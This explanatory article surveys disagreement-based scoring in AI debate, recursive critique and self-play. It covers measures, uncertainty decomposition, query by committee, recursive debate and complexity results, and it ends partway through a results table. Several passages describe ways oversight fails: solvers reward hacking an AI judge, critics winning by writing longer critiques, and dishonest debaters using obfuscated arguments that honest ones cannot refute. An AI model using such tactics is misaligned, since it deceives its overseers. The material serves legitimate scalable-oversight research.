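# Scoring Claims by Disagreement Among Solvers in AI Debate and Recursive Critique

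## Background: judging claims that no one can check directly

Scoring a claim by disagreement means asking several AI models to judge it separately and computing a number from how far their judgements differ. Researchers use such scores when nobody can check the claim directly, usually because the work behind it is too long or too technical for the person in charge. The idea appears in AI debate, where two models argue before a judge; in recursive critique, where critics examine other critics' work; and in self-play training, where one model writes questions for another to answer. There is no standard protocol of this name, only related designs from different groups with different aims. These designs differ even on whether disagreement among the models should count against a claim or in favour of whoever wrote it.

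### The oversight problem

Training a language model usually depends on a person or another model that can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a human can demonstrate or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when they go well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, a person can't judge even a finished, explained answer, because its flaw is too subtle to notice. One could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be hard to judge and may have flaws of their own.

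Their illustration is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One AI, Alice, claims that the proof is wrong, and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean. Reading the whole proof is hopeless, and reading only the lemma is not much better. But the judge can perhaps check one small inference, if somebody first finds the one that the dispute depends on.

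A judge who checks one random step of a long proof is unlikely to find a lone error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates the odds for a simpler case, a conference schedule that an AI claims is free of conflicts. If the organiser checks one of its J requirements, chosen uniformly at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. That guarantee is useful when J is forty. But in a proof with a hundred thousand inferences and one error, each random check has only a one in a hundred thousand chance of finding it, so the judge needs a hint about where to look.

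Having the AI argue its case is not enough either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. A strong model chose an answer and defended it while the judge asked questions. The judges were equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training the strong model on those verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

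Scalable oversight refers to methods for a weaker overseer to supervise an AI whose work it cannot fully check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want this supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, to stay reliable after models pass broadly human-level performance. Researchers can't tell whether such a method worked unless they can check the answers, so Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which they take from Cotra. The researchers choose a task at which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts, let the participants work with the model, and bring in the experts (or an answer key) only at the end. In their test, people with an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points.

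Much of the evidence on debate and critique comes from experiments of this kind, in which the experimenters know the answer but hide it from the judge. These experiments do not resolve a concern that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter raised in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that success on questions with a clear right answer, as in mathematics, may not carry over to questions without one.

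### Roles and rewards

Four roles recur. The judge is the human or model whose verdict or score determines the reward. A proposer writes the question or claim. A solver answers a question independently or estimates whether a claim is true, and is usually called a "verifier" when it checks someone else's answer. A critic looks for faults in an answer, and there is decent evidence that this helps people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), human labellers who saw model-written critiques found more flaws than labellers without them, in about the same time. One model can play several roles, and the names vary between papers. The "benchmarker" in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) both writes questions and criticises the answers, while the "Challenger" in *R-Zero* (2025) only writes questions.

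Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a mathematics problem, and the same model under a different prompt criticises the solution. A weaker judge, which receives no training itself, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

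Nothing in that rule pays for truth as such. It pays for whatever moves the judge, and the experiment shows how the two can come apart. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy, which they measured against an answer key that the training never used, began to fall. The standard term is reward hacking: the model learns to exploit errors in whatever scores it. With the critic present the judge held up much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% against 72.6% without one. (Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.)

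But the critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit restored the balance but restricted what a critic could explain. It is therefore useful to ask, for any reward rule, what the easiest way to earn the reward would be.

### Debate and recursive critique

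In debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, two agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and the game is zero-sum. Neither agent has to defend an assigned side, and an agent can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and the results so far are mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser whom the experimenters had randomly assigned the right or wrong answer. Judges also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, but debate helped little or not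 at all on most other tasks.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of recursive critique in which two respondents answer a question, and a critic compares their answers and gives a reasoned answer of its own. A second-level critic does the same with two such critiques, and further levels can be added. The judge rules only at the top level. The hope is that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, much as checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In a long proof, for instance, the critic has already marked the steps that matter. Unlike debate, recursive critique is not zero-sum, and the judge can reject both sides or accept what they agree on.

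Wen and colleagues tested recursive critique on 32 people with bachelor's degrees. On school-leaving mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for first answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. Some of that rise comes from extra work, since each critique of a critique builds on four earlier pieces of work. A majority vote over five first answers, which takes roughly the same total effort, reached 81.8%, leaving a gain of about nine points from recursive critique itself.

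Language models mostly gained nothing from the extra levels of critique. One result bears directly on disagreement, though it comes from Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small and now old model. On questions it found hard, the model as critic reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one correct and one incorrect response, which is little better than picking between them at random. When both responses were wrong, it succeeded 1.1% of the time.

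### Four steps, three uses

The procedure common to the designs that score disagreement has four steps:

1. A proposer states a claim or question.
2. Several solvers judge it independently.
3. The protocol computes a disagreement score, a number that depends only on how their judgements differ.
4. The protocol acts on that score.

The designs differ in the last step, where one possible action is to examine the claim further. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, trace this idea to query by committee, a 1992 method that selects the examples on which a committee of models disagrees most. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers trained several models to predict which of two short stretches of an agent's behaviour a person would prefer, then showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation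 to what they wanted, and on some tasks it made performance worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method, in which two AI advisers look for the crux of their dispute and revise their beliefs in light of it.

Another option is to lower the claim's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) averages the scores from several reward models (models that predict how good an output is) and subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance among them. With a plain average, a policy can gain reward from output that one model overrates, even if the others score it accurately. The penalty reduces the reward for such output.

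The remaining action is to reward the proposer. *R-Zero* rewards its Challenger for tasks about which a solver is uncertain, as measured by how consistent the solver's repeated answers are. Selvendran and Zhang add a reward for conflict among three solver variants. Both rewards are meant to produce practice questions near the limit of what the solvers can do, not to establish whether a particular claim is true.

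Few published systems match the four steps exactly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has no panel. A prover breaks a problem into subclaims, an estimator gives each a probability, and the prover uses those probabilities to choose which subclaim to dispute. In one set-up in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the proposer and critic win or lose together, so the critic gains nothing by disputing a correct solution. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* discards a question, with no win for either side, if a critic shows that the question is defective. A result about one of these designs may be weak evidence about the others.

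The long proof example shows how much depends on the last step. Bob, now the proposer, claims that Lemma 23.8 follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. Five solvers judge the claim separately, and three answer "true" while two answer "false". If the disagreement score is the share of solvers in the minority, it is 2/5, or 0.4, the highest possible with five solvers and a yes-or-no claim.

If the protocol sends every claim with a disagreement score above 0.3 to the judge, Bob's claim goes to the judge, and Bob neither gains nor loses anything until the judge has examined it. If the protocol instead subtracts the disagreement score from the share of solvers who accepted the claim, Bob's claim falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the protocol rewards the proposer with the disagreement score itself, Bob receives 0.4, the largest possible reward. The table compares his claim with others on which the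 solvers vote differently.

| Votes, true–false | Disagreement score | Goes to the judge? | Score after the mark-down | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3–2 (Bob's claim) | 0.4 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2–3 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0–5 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

If all five solvers answer "true", a claim gets the best possible mark under one rule and earns its author nothing under another. Under reinforcement learning, such differences would shape what Bob writes next. If the mark-down sets his reward, he does best with claims that all five solvers accept, even if they are all wrong. If disagreement sets his reward, he does best with claims that split the solvers, which could be difficult lemmas or merely ambiguous sentences.

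None of these numbers is calculated from whether the lemma actually follows. Only the protocol that calls in the judge has a step where someone tries to check this, and that step never happens when all the solvers agree on a mistake.

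## How disagreement is measured, and what it can mean

Bob's claim had a disagreement score of 0.4, which was the share of solvers in the minority. Other common measures are the variance of the solvers' probabilities, a score based on how common the leading answer is, and the entropy of the answers. These three are all zero when the solvers fully agree, but when they don't, the measures can rank the same two splits in opposite orders. The choice of measure therefore matters when a reward depends on the ranking.

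### Three measures

Variance measures disagreement when each solver gives a probability that a claim is true. If solver i gives probability pᵢ and the panel's average is p̄, the variance is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)² over the panel. It is 0 when every solver gives the same probability, and its maximum is 0.25, when half of them give 0 and half give 1. If three solvers are certain that Bob's lemma follows and two are certain that it doesn't, p̄ is 0.6 and the variance is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/5, or 0.24.

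Many questions have more than two possible answers, and solvers often return an answer without a probability. *R-Zero* has its solver attempt each question ten times and finds the plurality answer, the one that the solver gives most often. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the score is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The score equals 2·min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at 1 when exactly half of the attempts give the plurality answer. On a true-or-false claim, it is twice the minority share, so Bob's claim scores 0.8. Selvendran and Zhang drop the factor of two, which halves every value.

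*R-Zero* calls p the solver's "empirical accuracy", but p is the share of attempts that match the solver's most common answer. Training treats that answer as correct, using it as a pseudo-label, because there is no checked answer. This makes p different from a solve rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct according to a trusted check. For example, a solver that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten has a p of 0.9. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity and states that it measures agreement, not correctness.

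*R-Zero* makes a theoretical case for the score, citing a result that a solver's distance from an optimal policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant of the training method. This bound is largest at p = 1/2, so questions that split the solver evenly should leave it the most to learn. But the solver is rewarded for matching the pseudo-label, so the "optimal" policy in this argument favours the plurality answer, whether or not that answer is right.

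Entropy takes account of every answer. If sₖ is the share of solvers that give answer k, the entropy is

H = −Σ sₖ log sₖ

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists this measure, called "vote entropy", among the standard ways to measure disagreement in a committee of models. Selvendran and Zhang divide it by log N, where N is the number of solvers, so it ranges from 0 when all agree to 1 when all differ. With their three solvers, a two-to-one split gives 0.58.

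The table applies the measures to five solvers that each give one answer. The variance column treats each vote as a probability of 0 or 1, so it covers only true-or-false claims.

| How the five answers divide | Variance | Plurality share p | Plurality-share score | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 3–2 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
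| 2–2–1 | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 2–1–1–1 | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| All different | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Going from a 3–2 split to five different answers halves the plurality-share score but more than doubles the entropy. The contrast is sharper when the starting split is exactly even. Ten answers split 5–5 have a plurality-share score of 1 and an entropy of 0.30. If the ten instead consist of five different answers, each given twice, the score falls to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 0.70.

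The plurality-share score is a strange measure of disagreement when a question has many possible answers, because it gives 0.4 both to a panel with one dissenter and to a panel in which no two solvers agree. This is partly an advantage for the purpose of *R-Zero*, which notes that very low agreement often indicates an ill-posed question (one whose wording is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete in a way that changes the answer) or an unreliable pseudo-label. When *R-Zero* builds the solver's training set, it keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree. Entropy has the opposite weakness, since it gives the top score to a question so vague that every solver answers differently.

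Five answers split 2–2–1 get the same plurality-share score as five split 2–1–1–1, although a single changed answer in the 2–2–1 split could give the question a different pseudo-label. Wei and colleagues therefore keep a question only if the leading answer's share is at least a set multiple of the runner-up's.

Some apparent disagreement comes from how answers are counted. Selvendran and Zhang run a symbolic check for mathematically equivalent answers before they compute the entropy, because otherwise "1/2" and "0.5" would count as different answers. Dividing the entropy by log N, where N is the number of solvers, makes scores from panels of different sizes hard to compare. On a true-or-false claim, ten solvers can score at most about 0.30, while two solvers that disagree score 1.

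### Uncertainty within a solver and disagreement between solvers

The average of a panel's answers doesn't show how much its solvers disagree. Suppose two panels of five solvers each estimate the probability that a claim is true. In the first panel, every solver answers 0.5. In the second, the answers are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Both panels average 0.5, but only the second panel's solvers disagree, with two certain that the claim is true and two certain that it is false.

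A short piece of algebra separates the two situations. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ². The variance of the pᵢ equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄². When we add the two, the average of pᵢ² cancels and p̄ − p̄² remains, so

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the variance of a single true-or-false answer from a solver picked at random. On the right, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how unsure the solvers are individually, and the variance of the pᵢ measures how much they differ from one another.

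For the five undecided solvers, each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 and the variance is 0, so the total is 0.25 + 0. On the divided panel, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0 for the four certain solvers and 0.25 for the undecided one, so the average is 0.05. Four of the five probabilities are 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 4 × 0.5²/5, or 0.20. The total is again 0.25, this time made up of 0.05 + 0.20. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) gives similar examples with four image classifiers and concludes that the total alone is not enough to describe their predictions.

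Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) derive this decomposition from the law of total variance in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They interpret the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) as the squared error a forecaster would still expect after learning the true probability, and the variance as the extra error from not knowing it. They call the first aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. For questions with many possible answers, they treat each answer as its own yes-or-no question and add up the results. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same construction.

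Entropy has a matching decomposition. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the disagreement term to choose training examples on which the model is uncertain overall but each version of the model is confident.

The variance and entropy versions don't always match. Two solvers at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as two solvers at 0.8 and 1.0, 0.01, but the entropy version gives about 0.03 bits of disagreement for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. This may matter little in practice. When Sale and colleagues let five image classifiers skip the pictures with the highest total uncertainty, accuracy on the rest followed nearly the same curve under either version.

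Under this decomposition, *R-Zero*'s self-play score reflects only the solver's own uncertainty, because *R-Zero* samples one solver repeatedly and a panel of one has no disagreement between members. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on *R-Zero*, notes that the score captures only how confused the solver is.

Selvendran and Zhang try to add the missing part. Each of their three solvers answers a question ten times, and they compute the entropy of the three plurality answers. In their example, two solvers answer "A" every time and the third answers "B" every time. The pooled answers have p = 0.67, so their halved version of *R-Zero*'s score is 0.33, while the entropy is 0.58. They present this as low uncertainty with high disagreement, but the halved score can't exceed 0.5. On *R-Zero*'s own scale the score is 0.67, above the entropy. The measures differ more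 in the reverse case, where all three solvers answer "A" six times and "B" four times. *R-Zero*'s score for the pooled answers is then 0.8, but the three plurality answers are identical, so their entropy is 0.

Reducing each solver to its plurality answer discards how close the solver was to answering differently. Suppose five solvers give a claim probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. Their variance is about 0.0001. If each reports only the more likely verdict, they split 3–2, and the entropy is 0.42, the same as if all five were certain and split 3–2.

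Single answers are even less informative. If five solvers are all at 0.5 and each answers once, they will split 3–2 one way or the other in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 62.5% of the time. A panel at 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 will always split that way, so a 3–2 split in one round of votes isn't enough to tell the two panels apart. To distinguish them, each solver has to state a probability or answer many times.

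The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit language models only loosely. Lemma 23.8 either follows from Theorem 14.2 or doesn't, so a solver's probability of 0.5 for that claim doesn't reflect chance in the lemma. Sale and colleagues also start from a spread of probabilities meant to represent what remains unknown. Five language models with overlapping training data may be a poor substitute for that spread, especially if they share errors.

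### Query by committee

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) used disagreement for a narrower purpose, to choose which examples a teacher should label so that a learner needs as few labels as possible. The committee consists of several copies of the learner, all trained on the same labelled examples. Each copy picks at random one of the rules that fit those examples. The algorithm then finds an input that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and asks the teacher to label it.

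Their simplest example is a guessing game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and reveals whether each guess is too high or too low. Suppose the earlier replies have placed the number between 0.4 and 0.6. A random guess between 0 and 1 has a four in five chance of falling outside that interval, where the reply is already known. A guess of 0.5 halves the interval whatever the reply, which yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no reply can give. To find such a guess, each committee member picks a number at random from the interval. A guess with half of the members' numbers on either side will usually be near the middle, so the committee doesn't need to measure the interval.

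The learner's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions when they are chosen at random, but exponentially when the committee chooses them. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for the exponential rate, provided that the information from each question stays above some positive minimum. Their algorithm screens random inputs until one divides the committee, and Seung and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs become harder to find as the learner improves.

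In this method, the committee's split determines only which question goes to the teacher. The teacher supplies the label, and the method doesn't treat the committee's vote as evidence of the answer. Seung and colleagues assume that the teacher applies a fixed rule without error, that the learner can represent this rule exactly, and that all members have seen the same examples. Under these assumptions, members can disagree only because the examples don't yet determine the answer.

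*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) extended the method to cases where the labels involve chance. One example is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained classifier will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and no further training will help. A method that picks the examples on which one model is least certain could therefore waste labels on the coin. A committee does better because its well-trained members all give heads a probability close to 0.55. In the decomposition, almost all of the total uncertainty is each member's own uncertainty, and very little is disagreement.

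### Four causes of a split

Few of these assumptions hold when a panel of language models judges an AI's claim. The models may split because the question is difficult, because it is ambiguous and has no single right answer, because the outcome depends on chance, or because they differ in training data, training goals or values. For each cause, the table gives a claim on which five solvers might split 3–2 and a question that would help identify the cause.

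| Cause | Claim | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 8,633 is a prime number. | Does a trusted check show that one side made a mistake? |
| Ambiguity | There are eight whole numbers between 1 and 10. | Does the split disappear when the wording allows only one reading? |
| Chance | This fair coin will land heads on its next toss. | Do the solvers agree on the odds, with no further information available to settle the outcome? |
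| Differing training or values | A doctor may withhold a diagnosis from a patient if the family asks. | Does the split follow the solvers' training, and does it persist after they agree on the wording and the facts? |

If each solver votes once, all four claims have a variance of 0.24, a plurality-share score of 0.8 and a normalised entropy of 0.42. No formula applied to those votes can distinguish the claims, because the votes are the same for all four.

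The claim about 8,633 is false, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying 89 by 97. For a long proof, the overseer has no such trusted check. One could give the solvers more time or a hint and see whether they converge, but they might converge on the wrong answer.

Two solvers can disagree about how many whole numbers are between 1 and 10 and both be right. There are eight if "between" excludes 1 and 10, and ten if it includes them. Adding the word "strictly" would remove the ambiguity, but someone first has to suspect that the wording is the problem. Wei and colleagues warn that unclear questions, like difficult ones, can produce unreliable pseudo-labels, and that training on these can reinforce errors.

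Randomness can come from the solver as well as the event. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same model may answer "true" on one run and "false" on the next. Repeating the question many times reveals this variation, but not whether it occurs because the outcome is random or because the problem is too hard for the solver.

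Selvendran and Zhang deliberately include differently trained models in their panel. Two of their three solvers run the same Qwen3 model at different temperatures, and the third is a smaller Llama model from another developer. They treat conflict between solvers as a sign of difficulty. But if the Llama model alone dissents, the entropy is 0.58 whether the question is hard or the two models have merely learned different conventions. The doctor's case may have no answer that a check could confirm. Two models whose developers weigh honesty and family wishes differently could agree on every fact and still give opposite verdicts.

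If each solver gives a probability, the decomposition narrows the possible explanations. A fair coin should put every solver at 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.25 within solvers and 0 between them. A firm dispute over values could produce 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which gives 0.05 within and 0.20 between. But a difficult question can produce either pattern. Five solvers facing a theorem beyond their ability may all give 0.5, as they would for the coin. If some of them instead make a confident mistake, the numbers may match those of the dispute over values. An ambiguous question can also produce either pattern, depending on whether each solver wavers between two readings or sticks to one.

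## Using disagreement to choose what the judge examines

Disagreement among solvers can show a judge where to look, even though it doesn't reveal why they disagree. It doesn't have to indicate who is right, because the judge checks that next. In recursive debate, which takes this idea furthest, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other disputes one of them. They repeat this with the disputed claim until it is small enough for the judge to check.

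### A recursive debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with prime numbers. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but can't test every number in a huge range. Alice states how many primes the whole range contains and how many lie in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one half-count must be wrong too, because two correct half-counts would add up to the correct total. Bob picks a half that he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

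Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. The debate could go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two parts | True counts | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 91–93 |
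| 91–93 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 91 |

The judge tests 91, finds that it is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to Alice's previous count. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds and also end in a single test.

Bob's objections alone do not count against Alice. If she had started with the true total of 25, she could have answered each objection with true counts until the final test came out in her favour. Bob's objections determine which number the judge tests, and the result of that test decides who wins. A rule that subtracts a disagreement score would have penalized Alice for Bob's dissent even when he was wrong.

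If Bob also believes that 91 is prime, he has no reason to dispute the total of 26, and the judge never looks at 91. Unlike an ordinary panel member, Bob wins if he exposes a mistake, but he still has to be able to find it.

Most real questions can't be divided as neatly as a range of numbers. Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before, so the debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

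The holiday debate ends when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide, because a judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt quite sure about Bali.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let it see only a few pixels of each handwritten digit. Two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could select pixels but couldn't fake them, which Irving and colleagues consider essential. If the judge never sees a coin, for example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether it landed heads.

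### What the complexity results assume

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If Alice can supply a piece of evidence x for H to check, the range widens to NP, which covers questions of the form

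∃x H(q, x)

or "there is some x that H accepts". If Bob can reply with a statement y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

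This theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power, and that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the honest debater needs. To catch Alice in a false count of the primes up to 2ⁿ, Bob needs to know the true count for each half of the range, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. When n is 200, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is infeasible.

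Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove this burden in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as "does this study contain a clear flaw?" The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people. Only the judge consults actual people, so the amount of human labour needed for training depends on how many questions the judge asks.

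Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest protocol resembles the dispute over Lemma 23.8. Debater A writes out all T steps of a computation, debater B names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The protocol relies on cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate, so a dishonest debater has to keep its story consistent across copies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination that repeatedly halves the computation, as in the prime-number debate.

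People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another of their protocols treats human judgements as random. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out one study because of a clear methodological flaw, and has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 3/4. If B objects, the question goes to human raters. A wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw, and otherwise B wins. So a split among the raters doesn't count against A if A predicted it.

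Small errors in the individual probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the guarantee for this version needs a constant K that limits how sensitive the result is. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than about Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it stays constant only if K doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

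A constant number of samples can still be enormous. The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and samples the disputed step 192d² log 100 times. With the natural logarithm, that comes to about 20 million samples when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a variant of the theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a system for verifying proofs. These results show how the amount of human work grows, but they don't estimate how many people a real debate would need.

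*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts how many places in the transcript the judge must look at. That number grows with log n, where n is the size of the problem, so squaring the size only doubles the number of places. The judge can also follow very simple rules. With a·log n look-ups, each depending on the earlier answers, there are fewer than nᵃ places the judge could ever visit, so a table of polynomial length can list what to do in every case. But the count doesn't measure how hard each place is to understand, and a judge who has never heard of Theorem 14.2 may struggle with a single line that cites it.

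Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to work that a person could have verified by reading all of it carefully, and that they require debaters that predict human judgement very accurately. Whether debate would still work if the human answers were wrong on some questions remains an open problem.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Outside these assumptions, an honest debater can be right and still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the obfuscated argument problem, a name they take from Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. In it, a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument that the honest debater would need exponential time to refute.

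Prime numbers also illustrate this problem. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, because none in the lower half of that range does and none in the upper half does.

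Bob knows that at least one of these two subclaims is false. To be sure which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this kind on an ordinary computer. He needs to pick the right half about 1,000 times in a row. If he picks the wrong half even once, the remaining claim is true and the judge's final check favours Alice, even if she doesn't know where the factor is either.

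In this case the judge could skip the debate and run the quick test. The danger is in questions where Bob has good reasons to reject the conclusion but can't convey them to the judge. For instance, he may have seen many similar proofs fail. The judge then has a detailed argument from Alice, and Bob can't name a faulty step in it.

Asking more solvers may not help. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. A sensible solver should give each step a 99% chance of being true. If every member of the panel does the same, the variance is zero at every step, including the false one. Bob can still dispute a step at random, but he will pick the false one only about once in a hundred debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to handle such arguments by having one player assign probabilities to the subclaims.

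Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by covering only arguments of polynomial length, which a person could have judged in full. The honest debater can therefore check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate design could handle arguments too long for anyone to read while still giving the honest debater an efficient way to win.

### Do critiques of critiques beat a vote?

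Recursive critique instead narrows the judge's task by having each critic compare two pieces of work from the level below, which makes the points where they differ an obvious place to look. To find out whether this comparison adds anything beyond the extra effort, Wen and colleagues counted each answer or critique as one unit of work. A critique takes three units, including the two answers it compares. A critique of critiques takes five, and a third level takes seven.

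At five units, the critique of critiques was compared with a majority vote among first answers and a majority vote among critiques. It was also compared with a naive vote, which adds no new reasoning and takes the most common answer from all earlier levels, breaking ties at random. With only two first answers, a naive vote is on average no better than one answer, because it follows them when they agree and picks one at random when they differ. On the mathematics questions it scored 66.4%, almost the same as a single answer, whereas critics who saw the same pairs reached 82.5%, so they were clearly doing more than counting answers.

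There is less evidence for the next level. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all five tests, which came from Chinese school-leaving, English-language and civil-service examinations. The two majority votes took about as much effort as the critique of critiques.

| Test | Single first answer | Vote of first answers | Vote of critiques | Critique of critiques | Naive vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
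| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 | 81.3 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 77.3 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
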